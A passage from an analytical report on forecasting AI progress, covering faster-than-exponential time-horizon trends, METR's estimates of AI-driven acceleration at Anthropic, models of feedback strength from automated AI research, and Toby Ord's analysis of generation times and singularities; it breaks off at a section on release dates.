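### Faster than exponential?

An invented example shows why a horizon might grow faster than exponentially. About once every ten hours, a model makes an error that would ruin its task, but it catches and repairs some of these errors. If it catches half, its 50% horizon is 14 hours. If that share then rises by ten percentage points with each release, the horizon goes to 17 hours, then 23, 35 and 69. These are increases of 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, even though the share rises by the same amount each time. At the next release the model catches every error and the horizon is infinite.

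Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt argues that something like this has already happened for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. A model can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them, so it can recover from most mistakes. In March 2026, he guessed that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, perhaps 20 times METR's figure. His system had completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two software projects. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, it made a few days' to a little over a week's progress.

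Forecasters often model this pattern by assuming that each doubling takes, say, 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many take 40 months. The forecast horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at sixteen minutes or sixteen hours.

In 2025 the blogger titotal made this a main objection to the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Titotal argued that the curve reaches infinity by assumption and that the data gave little reason to prefer it to an exponential. The modelers defended the curve on conceptual grounds. They argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length as well as people would have an unlimited horizon, and that to reach it, growth must at some point become faster than any exponential. That is a good reason to expect faster growth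 eventually, but it doesn't show whether the change comes at a horizon of ten hours or ten thousand, which the forecast depends on.

The historical data don't settle whether growth is faster than exponential. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, one curve that reaches infinity in finite time. GPT-5's results in August 2025 also counted against the particular curve in *AI 2027*. One of tdo's readers pointed out that this curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. But doubling times are shorter in more recent windows, as they would be if growth were faster than exponential.

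A single change of slope would produce the same shortening. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster recent trend to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it used a small part of their compute, but they could not keep doing so once it used a large part. The article therefore forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. If it does, extending the 89-day trend to a working year would overestimate progress, and assuming further acceleration would overestimate it more.

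### The unit of progress

In the invented example, the share of errors caught rose in a straight line and the horizon rose faster than exponentially, though both described the same models. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point with chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An Elo rating, the usual measure of a chess player's strength, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, its rating improves linearly while its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.8 a year, and neither description is more correct than the other.

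Ord also compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure that can go to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. An infinite horizon on METR's tasks would mean that a model could do tasks of that kind perfectly at any length, but the model could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from little data. A horizon that curves upwards is therefore weaker evidence of self-accelerating research than it looks.

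The ECI behaves like the chess rating, since its steady rise of 15 points a year corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Acceleration means a steeper line on the ECI and a shorter doubling time on the horizon scale. The two usually occur together, but they don't have to. If each extra ECI point lengthened the horizon by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time would shrink even while the ECI kept rising at 15 points a year.

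Epoch AI finds that the trend in the leading scores became steeper once, in April 2024, when its slope almost doubled. Two straight lines that meet at that date fit the scores better than one. AI can hardly have caused this by helping with research, because GPT-4, released a year earlier, had a time horizon of less than four minutes. Since the slope can almost double for other reasons, a forecaster who sees it happen again needs further evidence before attributing it to AI.

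### How large a change would show

Suppose the ECI has been growing by 15 points a year, and a company then releases six models at equal intervals over half a year. Each model's score differs from the underlying trend by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumed value). The standard error of the slope fitted to the six scores is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the sum of the release dates' squared distances from the middle date. With dates in years, that sum is 0.175, so the standard error is 1.5/√0.175, or about 3.6 points a year.

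If the pace has doubled to 30 points, the difference of 15 is more than four standard errors, and the company can be confident that it isn't due to chance. A rise of a third, to 20 points, is only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

| Releases | Standard error of the slope | Smallest rise that clearly shows (two standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in half a year | 3.6 points a year | 7.2 points a year |
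| 6 in a year | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 12 in a year | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Waiting helps more than releasing more models. The same six releases spread over a year would reveal a rise from 15 to 20.

This is a best case, because real scatter is less regular. If the last of the six releases scores 5 points above the line, roughly as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's version of the index, the estimated slope rises by 7 points a year, so one good model can look like a trend. According to thezvi, the results from Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the old pace otherwise unchanged.

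### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety rules, treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development as a warning sign. This means that the pace of progress has at least doubled for a sustained period and that AI is the cause.

In April 2026 the first part was close to being met, but Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's progress. Anthropic must therefore have attributed much of the jump in its models' scores to something other than AI.

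In its August risk report, Anthropic kept to that judgement with less confidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. A saturated test can't show that a model is still below a threshold, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and staff judgement. METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

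Estimates rose through the autumn. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 about 1.7x. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Before the Opus release, METR (2026) had distinguished the question of whether the new model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic from the question of whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. Only the second can be answered from a trend in scores, because a model's score reflects the help its developers had from earlier models.

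METR's November assessment found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, this estimate was higher than the Haiku figure because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three, whose training ended between July and October. Their scores extend the series past Mythos Preview and, like the October staff poll, suggest that Mythos Preview began a higher trend.

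The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggests this may differ from the Anthropic-only estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR estimates about 2x and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

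Even the lower end would have surprised some close observers. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### What caused the steeper trend

More compute is the most obvious alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for a steeper capability trend. Compute growth would have to speed up to explain it, because the old trend already reflected growth at a constant rate. Greenblatt expected this in 2026, when he predicted a substantial increase in training compute with large returns. METR is confident that compute growth at Anthropic didn't speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

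Better training methods are harder to rule out as an explanation. People may simply have found good ideas, as they seem to have done in 2024, and METR says factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

Some of the change could come from the benchmarks. Anthropic's index measures tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. If a company shifts its effort towards such training, the index speeds up more than general ability does. Dating could also contribute, because unreleased models enter the record when their training ends. If older models entered only at release, perhaps months after training, the recent line would look too steep unless someone corrected for the difference.

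METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI speeds up progress by less than 2x. If the pace rose from 15 points a year to 30, AI would be responsible for 12 of the 15 extra points. Without that contribution the pace would be 18, so AI's speedup would be 30/18, or about 1.7x. The same calculation gives 1.2x at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1x at the top. AI must also have helped a little before the acceleration. If it already provided a 1.1x speedup then, the total today is 1.8x.

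On these numbers, Anthropic is near its "dramatic acceleration" threshold but probably below it. However, thezvi quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the company looks to have crossed it already. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.7x from 2x, and at the current rate of growth the gap would soon close anyway.

The 80% figure is the weakest number in the chain. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the exact amount was hard to determine.

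A straight trend doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI either. Early in 2026, before the unreleased models had extended the series, Kwa argued that nobody could exclude a 2x uplift at the leading company, though his own median guess was lower. A reader objected that the time-horizon trend should then have bent upwards. Kwa replied that METR's benchmark might be too imprecise to show a bend, or that one-off gains from reinforcement learning might have faded just as AI's help grew. For example, if the pace without AI fell from 15 points a year to 10 while AI's speedup rose from 1x to 1.5x, the index would still rise by 15 points a year, but AI would by then account for a third of its progress.

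## How strong the feedback from better models to faster progress is

Extending a capability trend assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing as before. If better models speed up research, they cause part of the trend themselves, and a line through past scores doesn't show how large that part is. Suppose two companies each gain 15 ECI points a year, the first because it keeps hiring people and buying chips, the second because its models do more of the research every year. If both stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow at the first but might keep accelerating at the second.

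Suppose a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%, which in time makes its algorithms 10% more efficient than they would have been. More efficient algorithms give it better models, which add another 5% to research effort. That makes the algorithms another 5% more efficient, the next round adds 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to 20%, so feedback doubles the effect of the hiring, but each round's gain shrinks toward zero. If a 10% gain in efficiency instead added 12% to research effort, each round would be larger than the last, and progress would accelerate with no further hiring.

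The strength of the feedback is the gain in one round divided by the gain in the previous round, so it is 0.5 if gains halve each round and 1.2 if they grow by a fifth. Acceleration sustains itself only if the strength is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which compares the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. This threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of capability, so no benchmark score can show when progress crosses it.

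### The parts of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* research effort, which combines staff, compute for experiments and AI labour. In a common version of the model, efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^φ

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. If φ were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed research effort. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. At φ = 0.5, a company that has quadrupled its efficiency makes improvements that are twice as large in absolute terms, but half as large in percentage terms, with the same research effort.

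AI adds a loop to this model. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model adds to research effort. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

[λ/(1 − φ)] × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *e* is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and *c* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each extra 1% of effort. The whole product is the strength of the feedback.

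Forecasters can calculate the return to research without knowing λ and φ separately. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of both efficiency and research effort at threefold a year, which makes the return 1. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 estimate for language models. For research effort, they average the growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

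They estimate *c* from Epoch AI's data on models' scores and training compute, assuming that a gain in efficiency raises scores as much as an equal gain in compute. Their value of 6.5 means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, and a tenfold gain adds 15. With a return of 1, the feedback sustains itself if a 0.065-point gain increases research effort by at least 1%, so a whole point must increase it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

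Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much uplift each point has added, using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and use the 4x from Anthropic's staff poll for the end. Because gains compound, they divide the natural logarithm of 4 by 16, which gives 0.087, or about 9% per point.

Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of 0.56. The same 16 points represent almost twelve times the effective compute, so they would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12 for the feedback strength to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. Even at 0.56, it would eventually more than double the effect of any outside boost to research, such as a round of hiring.

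### How far to trust the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported 4x uplift is very probably too high, and a lower figure would make their conclusion safer. If the true uplift was 1.55x, as Redwood Research guessed, each point accounted for only 2.7%.

The 4x also measures only labour, whereas research effort includes compute for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, a 4x uplift multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 2.9% per point. One point would have to make staff about 50% more productive to add 15% to research effort through labour alone. It is hard to believe that Opus 4.8 made people who were already using Opus 4.7 that much more productive.

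The calculation also mixes two models, because Anthropic's staff were describing the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, while the points are for Opus 4.8. The value would be 6.9% per point if Mythos Preview was 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9.9% if it was 14 points above.

The value of each point may also be rising, which would make the present feedback stronger than the average suggests. Suppose that uplift rose from 1x to 1.25x over the first eight points and from 1.25x to 4x over the next eight. Each point would be worth 2.8% in the first half and 14.5% in the second, which is close to the threshold, though the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rise of this kind. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

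Estimates of the return to research are no more certain. In the table, research effort always grows 3x a year, and only the growth of algorithmic efficiency varies, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Return to research | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of feedback if a point is worth 8.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
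| 2.5x (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3x (initial training) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest estimate reverses the conclusion, but it doesn't fit well with the other inputs. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute four- to fivefold, the ECI should have risen by 24 or 25 points a year, but it rose by about 15. If efficiency grew threefold, the ECI should have risen by 16 to 18 points a year, which is much closer.

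Cunningham and colleagues also propose estimating *e* from spending. Older research on the trade-off between training and running costs implies that an extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If running AI models took a tenth of the research budget, a point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. To reach the threshold, running models would have to take at least half the budget. No company publishes this share. The method also assumes that companies already spend the ideal amount on AI labour, which is doubtful because the share of OpenAI's research compute used by its coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, from almost nothing.

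### Following the feedback from release to release

Cunningham and colleagues write that tracking the strength of the feedback, and extrapolating when it might cross 1, is arguably the most important measurement in the subject. The table gives rough first estimates based on Anthropic's staff surveys. Apart from the first row, the figures are this report's own calculations, not results from the paper. Each is the logarithm of the increase in uplift divided by the number of ECI points gained, and the last two columns assume a return to research of 1.

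| Change in reported uplift | ECI points gained | Value of one point | Strength if labour is all of research effort | Strength if labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x to 4x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 16 | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.25x to 4x, seven months at 15 points a year | 8.75 | 13% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 1.25x to 4x, corrected to 12.5 months | 15.6 | 7.4% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
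| 4x to 12x, seven months at 15 points a year | 8.75 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 4x to 12x, seven months at 1.9 times that pace | 16.6 | 6.6% | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The 12.5 months come from the AI Futures Project's correction for Mythos Preview. That correction is debatable for forecasting a date, but it is clearly right here because the condition concerns research effort per *point*, not per month. If Mythos Preview was a year's worth of progress ahead of the earlier model, a year's worth of points produced the extra uplift. So 7.4% is a better estimate than 13%, and for the same reason 6.6% is better for the period up to October. A forecaster who had the models' measured scores would not need to convert months into points.

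If staff overstate their uplift multiplier by the same proportion in both surveys, the error cancels because the estimate uses only the ratio between them. But if they reported 1.25x accurately in September 2025 and their true uplift the following spring was 1.75x, each point increased uplift by only about 2%.

These figures can't show whether the feedback is getting stronger, let alone when it might reach 1. The gap between 7.4% and 6.6% is smaller than the likely error in any of the surveys, and the surveys polled different groups of people. At most, the table supports the conclusion that the feedback is below 1 even if Anthropic's staff are right about their own speed, provided the return to research isn't much above 1.

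### Feedback after full automation

Forethought starts its models at the point when AI has already replaced every human researcher, so it doesn't have to measure how much today's AI adds to research. Any improvement in software then directly enlarges the research workforce. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. At an *r* of 1.2, doubling the effort makes software 2.3 times as good, which supplies enough AI labour to make the next doubling quicker. At 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as good, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

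Researchers have estimated *r* from past gains in efficiency. Davidson and colleagues list values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who made the original case for this kind of explosion in 2025, settled on a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited compute.

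Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought began with the image recognition figure, which they considered the best data, and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after initial training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
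| Researchers stop getting larger machines to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

They then set a range from a third of the final value to three times that value, or 0.4 to 3.6, which gives acceleration a probability of about 60%. That probability depends heavily on their earlier choices. For instance, they doubled *r* to account for capability, as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 gives a final value of about 1.0 and a probability of about 50%, while using 2.5 gives 1.5 and almost 70%.

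Their simulations start when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that this immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In 57% of the simulations, AI then advances at least as much within one year as it would in three years at the recent pace. In 18%, it advances at least as much within one year as it would in ten.

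The feedback contributes little to these headline numbers. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one takes software progress at six times the recent pace. Their assumed range for the initial jump alone gives a 60% chance of at least 6x. Fitting ten years into one takes 20x, which has a 17% chance under the same range. The simulated feedback speeds up some runs and slows down others, so adding it barely changes the overall probabilities. With all inputs at their medians, software has to double 20 times before its pace doubles once. Long before that, *r* drops below 1, because the model makes returns shrink as software nears its limit.

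Most of the forecast depends on the initial jump, for which there is little evidence. In one survey, five researchers estimated the total speedup at between 2x and 20x. The estimate of the distance to the limit of software is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden compare the efficiency of AI training with that of human learning, then multiply rough estimates of how far human learning could itself improve. They describe their model as "garbage in, garbage out" and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

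### Two conditions instead of one

In Forethought's models, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption and sets separate conditions for efficiency and capability. Tasks that only humans can do limit progress until AI becomes capable of them, but as more tasks are automated, a company must spread the same chips over all of them unless efficiency also improves. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on whichever of the two improves more slowly.

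Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07 by comparing how fast AI has become cheaper to run with how fast research labour has grown. He estimates the capability return from the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work, which gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the required 1. But this estimate assumes that a task's length is the only obstacle to automating it, so it probably underestimates how long people will be needed for research judgement.

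When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49% of cases had both returns above 1. He warns against reading this share as a probability. Efficiency growth mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The share was 0% in the fifth of cases where efficiency growth was slowest and 85% in the fifth where it was fastest.

Three models that differ in almost everything else depend on a similar ratio of software improvement to research growth, estimated at 1, 1.07 and 1.2. All three estimates are close to the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and their errors are much larger than their distance from it. Present data are therefore too imprecise to show whether fully automated research would accelerate or slow down.

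### Adding chips and money

Chip design and chip production can also form feedback loops with AI progress. Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* is perhaps 4 for chip design, and somewhat lower but still comfortably above 1 after allowing for physical limits. They are even more confident that *r* exceeds 1 for robots that build chip factories. They think acceleration is about 50% likely from software alone, 75% with chip design, and 90% with chip production as well, because the values of *r* add up when the loops work together.

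*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, research in one field raises productivity in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research plus only 5% automation elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time. The simulation takes full automation of software research as given, so it can't help forecasters predict when that will happen.

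The economic loop already operates within AI companies, which use revenue from better models to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues include it in an extended version of their condition, in which a software loop with a strength of 0.56 could be enough if money and data added another 0.44. They don't calibrate this version because it would require five more elasticities. One is how much a better model increases a company's budget, which is hard to measure when investors fund most of the spending based on their expectations.

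Companies can also strengthen one another's feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can pass the threshold even if no member does alone. For example, each of three companies might have a feedback strength of 0.6 from its own improvements and gain another 0.3 from each rival's published work, for a total of 1.2. Secrecy about methods weakens this effect. A forecast based on Anthropic's data alone would miss it.

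### How the feedback can fade

Even if the threshold is crossed, progress may not keep accelerating, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration a "growth spurt" if it ends when AI runs out of the kinds of improvement it is good at.

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, making training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other process still uses 50 units.

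Some kinds of improvement also have little room left. If the routines that carry out calculations on a chip already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their speed. AI will probably help most with this kind of work, because testing whether a program runs faster is quick, whereas judging a new model design takes expensive training runs. The first signs of strong feedback may therefore come from the kinds of improvement that will reach their limits soonest.

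Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. At first the agents found improvements much more cheaply than people, whose work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. But the agents' progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence about how far AI could go in a company's full research programme.

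Feedback can also stay strong for only some kinds of work. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at work whose results are hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then keep accelerating while the economic value of AI grew at its old pace.

### Algorithms that need more compute

The usual way to calculate efficiency assumes that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so that either can make up for the other. But research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which capability is

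*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Under the usual formula, *C* = *A* × *T*, capability would have risen to 10,000. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could in that case produce a flood of better algorithms and hardly any better models.

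Davidson and Houlden's fourth adjustment corrects for the same problem. For image recognition, efficiency doubled every nine months by a measure that includes gains from larger machines, but every sixteen months at a fixed level of capability. They therefore cut *r* by almost half.

A good reply is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how well that would work, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

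Data could also limit the feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists it alongside compute for experiments as something that could slow software progress. Filtering the text used in initial training probably gives a one-off gain. But AI might be able to produce more of the exercises used in later training, which would let the gains from them grow as models improve.

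### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like from AI companies:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, from which outsiders could estimate the growth of algorithmic efficiency;
- total research spending, and how much of it goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI models;
- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior people from senior ones;
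- the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how well it does on real training problems when working alone.

Tadepalli's results suggest that the most important gap is in the data on efficiency. In its note on the economics paper, METR instead identifies the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and calls the paper's calibration "very loose". METR's choice seems right for predicting the next year or two, because the current strength of the feedback depends on what each new model adds to research, while Tadepalli's two conditions describe where progress eventually leads.

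Cunningham and colleagues would like to measure this with a randomised trial in which a company gives some researchers its newest model and others the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that was the main problem with METR's second trial. If labour has a weight of one third, a model one ECI point better would have to make people about 50% more productive for the feedback to reach 1. Even a small trial could detect an effect that large.

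## How long each round of improvement takes

The strength of the feedback is the ratio of each round's gain to the last, so it doesn't measure how long a round takes. At a strength of 1.2, gains are about six times as large after ten rounds. Ten rounds take five years if each lasts six months, but only ten months if each lasts one month. A forecaster therefore also needs to know the length of a round, called the generation time.

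In each round, researchers look for better methods, and the company then trains a model with them, tests it, gives it to its own staff and releases it to customers. The feedback starts before release, because the model begins to speed up research once staff are using it.

These stages can overlap from one model to the next. Suppose a company needs nine months to take a model from the first experiments to internal use, and starts a new one every three months. Staff then get a new model every three months, but each one can help from the start only with models that arrive at least nine months after it.

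### Smooth equations and separate rounds

Most mathematical models of the feedback, including the one Cunningham and colleagues use, are differential equations. In these models, progress is continuous, and every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that this simplification can change the outcome.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current value. If it grows continuously, it reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and infinity after exactly a year. If it grows in one-year rounds, it reaches only 2 after the first round, then 6, 42 and 1,806. Growth in rounds is still faster than any exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

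If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, even under a steeper rule.

Smoothing the steps of improvement into a continuous curve does little harm when rounds are very short, but it does more when they take months. Ord's example of short rounds is a microphone 30 metres from its speaker, where feedback raises the volume in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

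### Ord's theorem

Let *C*ₙ be capability after *n* rounds, Δ*C*ₙ the gain from a round and *T*ₙ the time round *n* takes. Ord proves that capability reaches a singularity, or infinity in finite time, if and only if

Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ*ΔC*ₙ is infinite

The rounds must get shorter fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and their total gain must grow without limit. Large gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

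The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AIs running on those computers do all the research needed for the next doubling. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

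Even if the length of each round shrinks toward zero, the total can grow without limit, as it does when rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. Ten years would be enough for about 12,000 of these rounds, so capability would still be finite at the end even if each round multiplied it by an enormous factor. Infinitely many of Solomonoff's rounds fit into a finite time, and adding a single point in each would be enough to make capability infinite.

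Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves:

*D*ₙ = *T*ₙ / log₂(*C*ₙ/*C*ₙ₋₁)

Rounds of different lengths can give the same doubling time. It is one month both for a one-month round that doubles capability and for a two-month round that quadruples it. Doubling times can also shrink when every round takes equally long. If each round takes six months, but the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four and the third by eight, the doubling time falls from six months to three, then two. If this pattern continues, the doubling time shrinks towards zero without a singularity. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth but not of a singularity.

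The theorem assumes that each round adds a finite amount on the chosen scale, which need not be true of a time horizon.

### Rounds that cannot shrink to zero

In an invented example, the first round takes four months of research and two months of training and testing. Each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as in the round before, but nobody can shorten the training and testing.

| Round | Research | Whole round | Total time so far | Total without the fixed two months |
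|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 31.8 | 11.8 |

The company completes only two rounds in twelve months, whereas infinitely many would fit if no part of a round took a fixed time. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the fixed part limits how much faster rounds can get. Their length approaches two months but never falls below it, so rounds can never come more than three times as often as at the start.

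If each round doubles capability, growth speeds up from one doubling every six months towards one every two months. Ord finds such a path plausible. In it, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially while rounds are getting shorter. Once rounds can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before, until capability approaches its own limit.

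A forecaster would see little sign of this in the early rounds. The second round in the example is 22% shorter than the first. If each later round were also 22% shorter than the one before, the third would take 3.6 months, and infinitely many rounds would fit into 27 months. In the example, only seven rounds are complete after 27 months, but the third takes 3.8 months, which is less than a week longer. No company could distinguish that difference from an ordinary delay.

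Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Delay and carry-over

The delay also limits how fast a self-sustaining acceleration can build up. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a small extra improvement grows at a rate of at most

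ln(*R*)/τ

where *R* is the strength of the feedback and τ is the time before an improvement comes back as faster research. If *R* is 1.2 and τ is half a year, the extra improvement grows by at most 1.2x every six months, or 1.44x a year. Cutting the delay to three months raises the limit to about 2.1x a year. More staff and chips can bring growth closer to this limit, but they can't raise it unless they also shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback.

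The strength depends partly on how much of an improvement carries over to the next model. Suppose the feedback would have a strength of 1.5 if the company could use everything its AI contributed. If 80% survives testing, review and training, the strength is 1.2. If 60% survives, it is 0.9, and the acceleration fades. A team that includes many people can carry over more than an unsupervised AI whose results fail evaluation, if the team checks and adopts its AI's work efficiently.

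The paper lists delay and carry-over as quantities to measure but contains no measurements of either, so its half-year delay is an assumption. Its other scenarios use delays of 0.3 years for laboratories with rapid internal cycles and one year for improvements passing between rival blocs.

### What release dates show

The easiest substitute for a measured generation time is the interval between releases. Six of Anthropic's releases show the difficulty.

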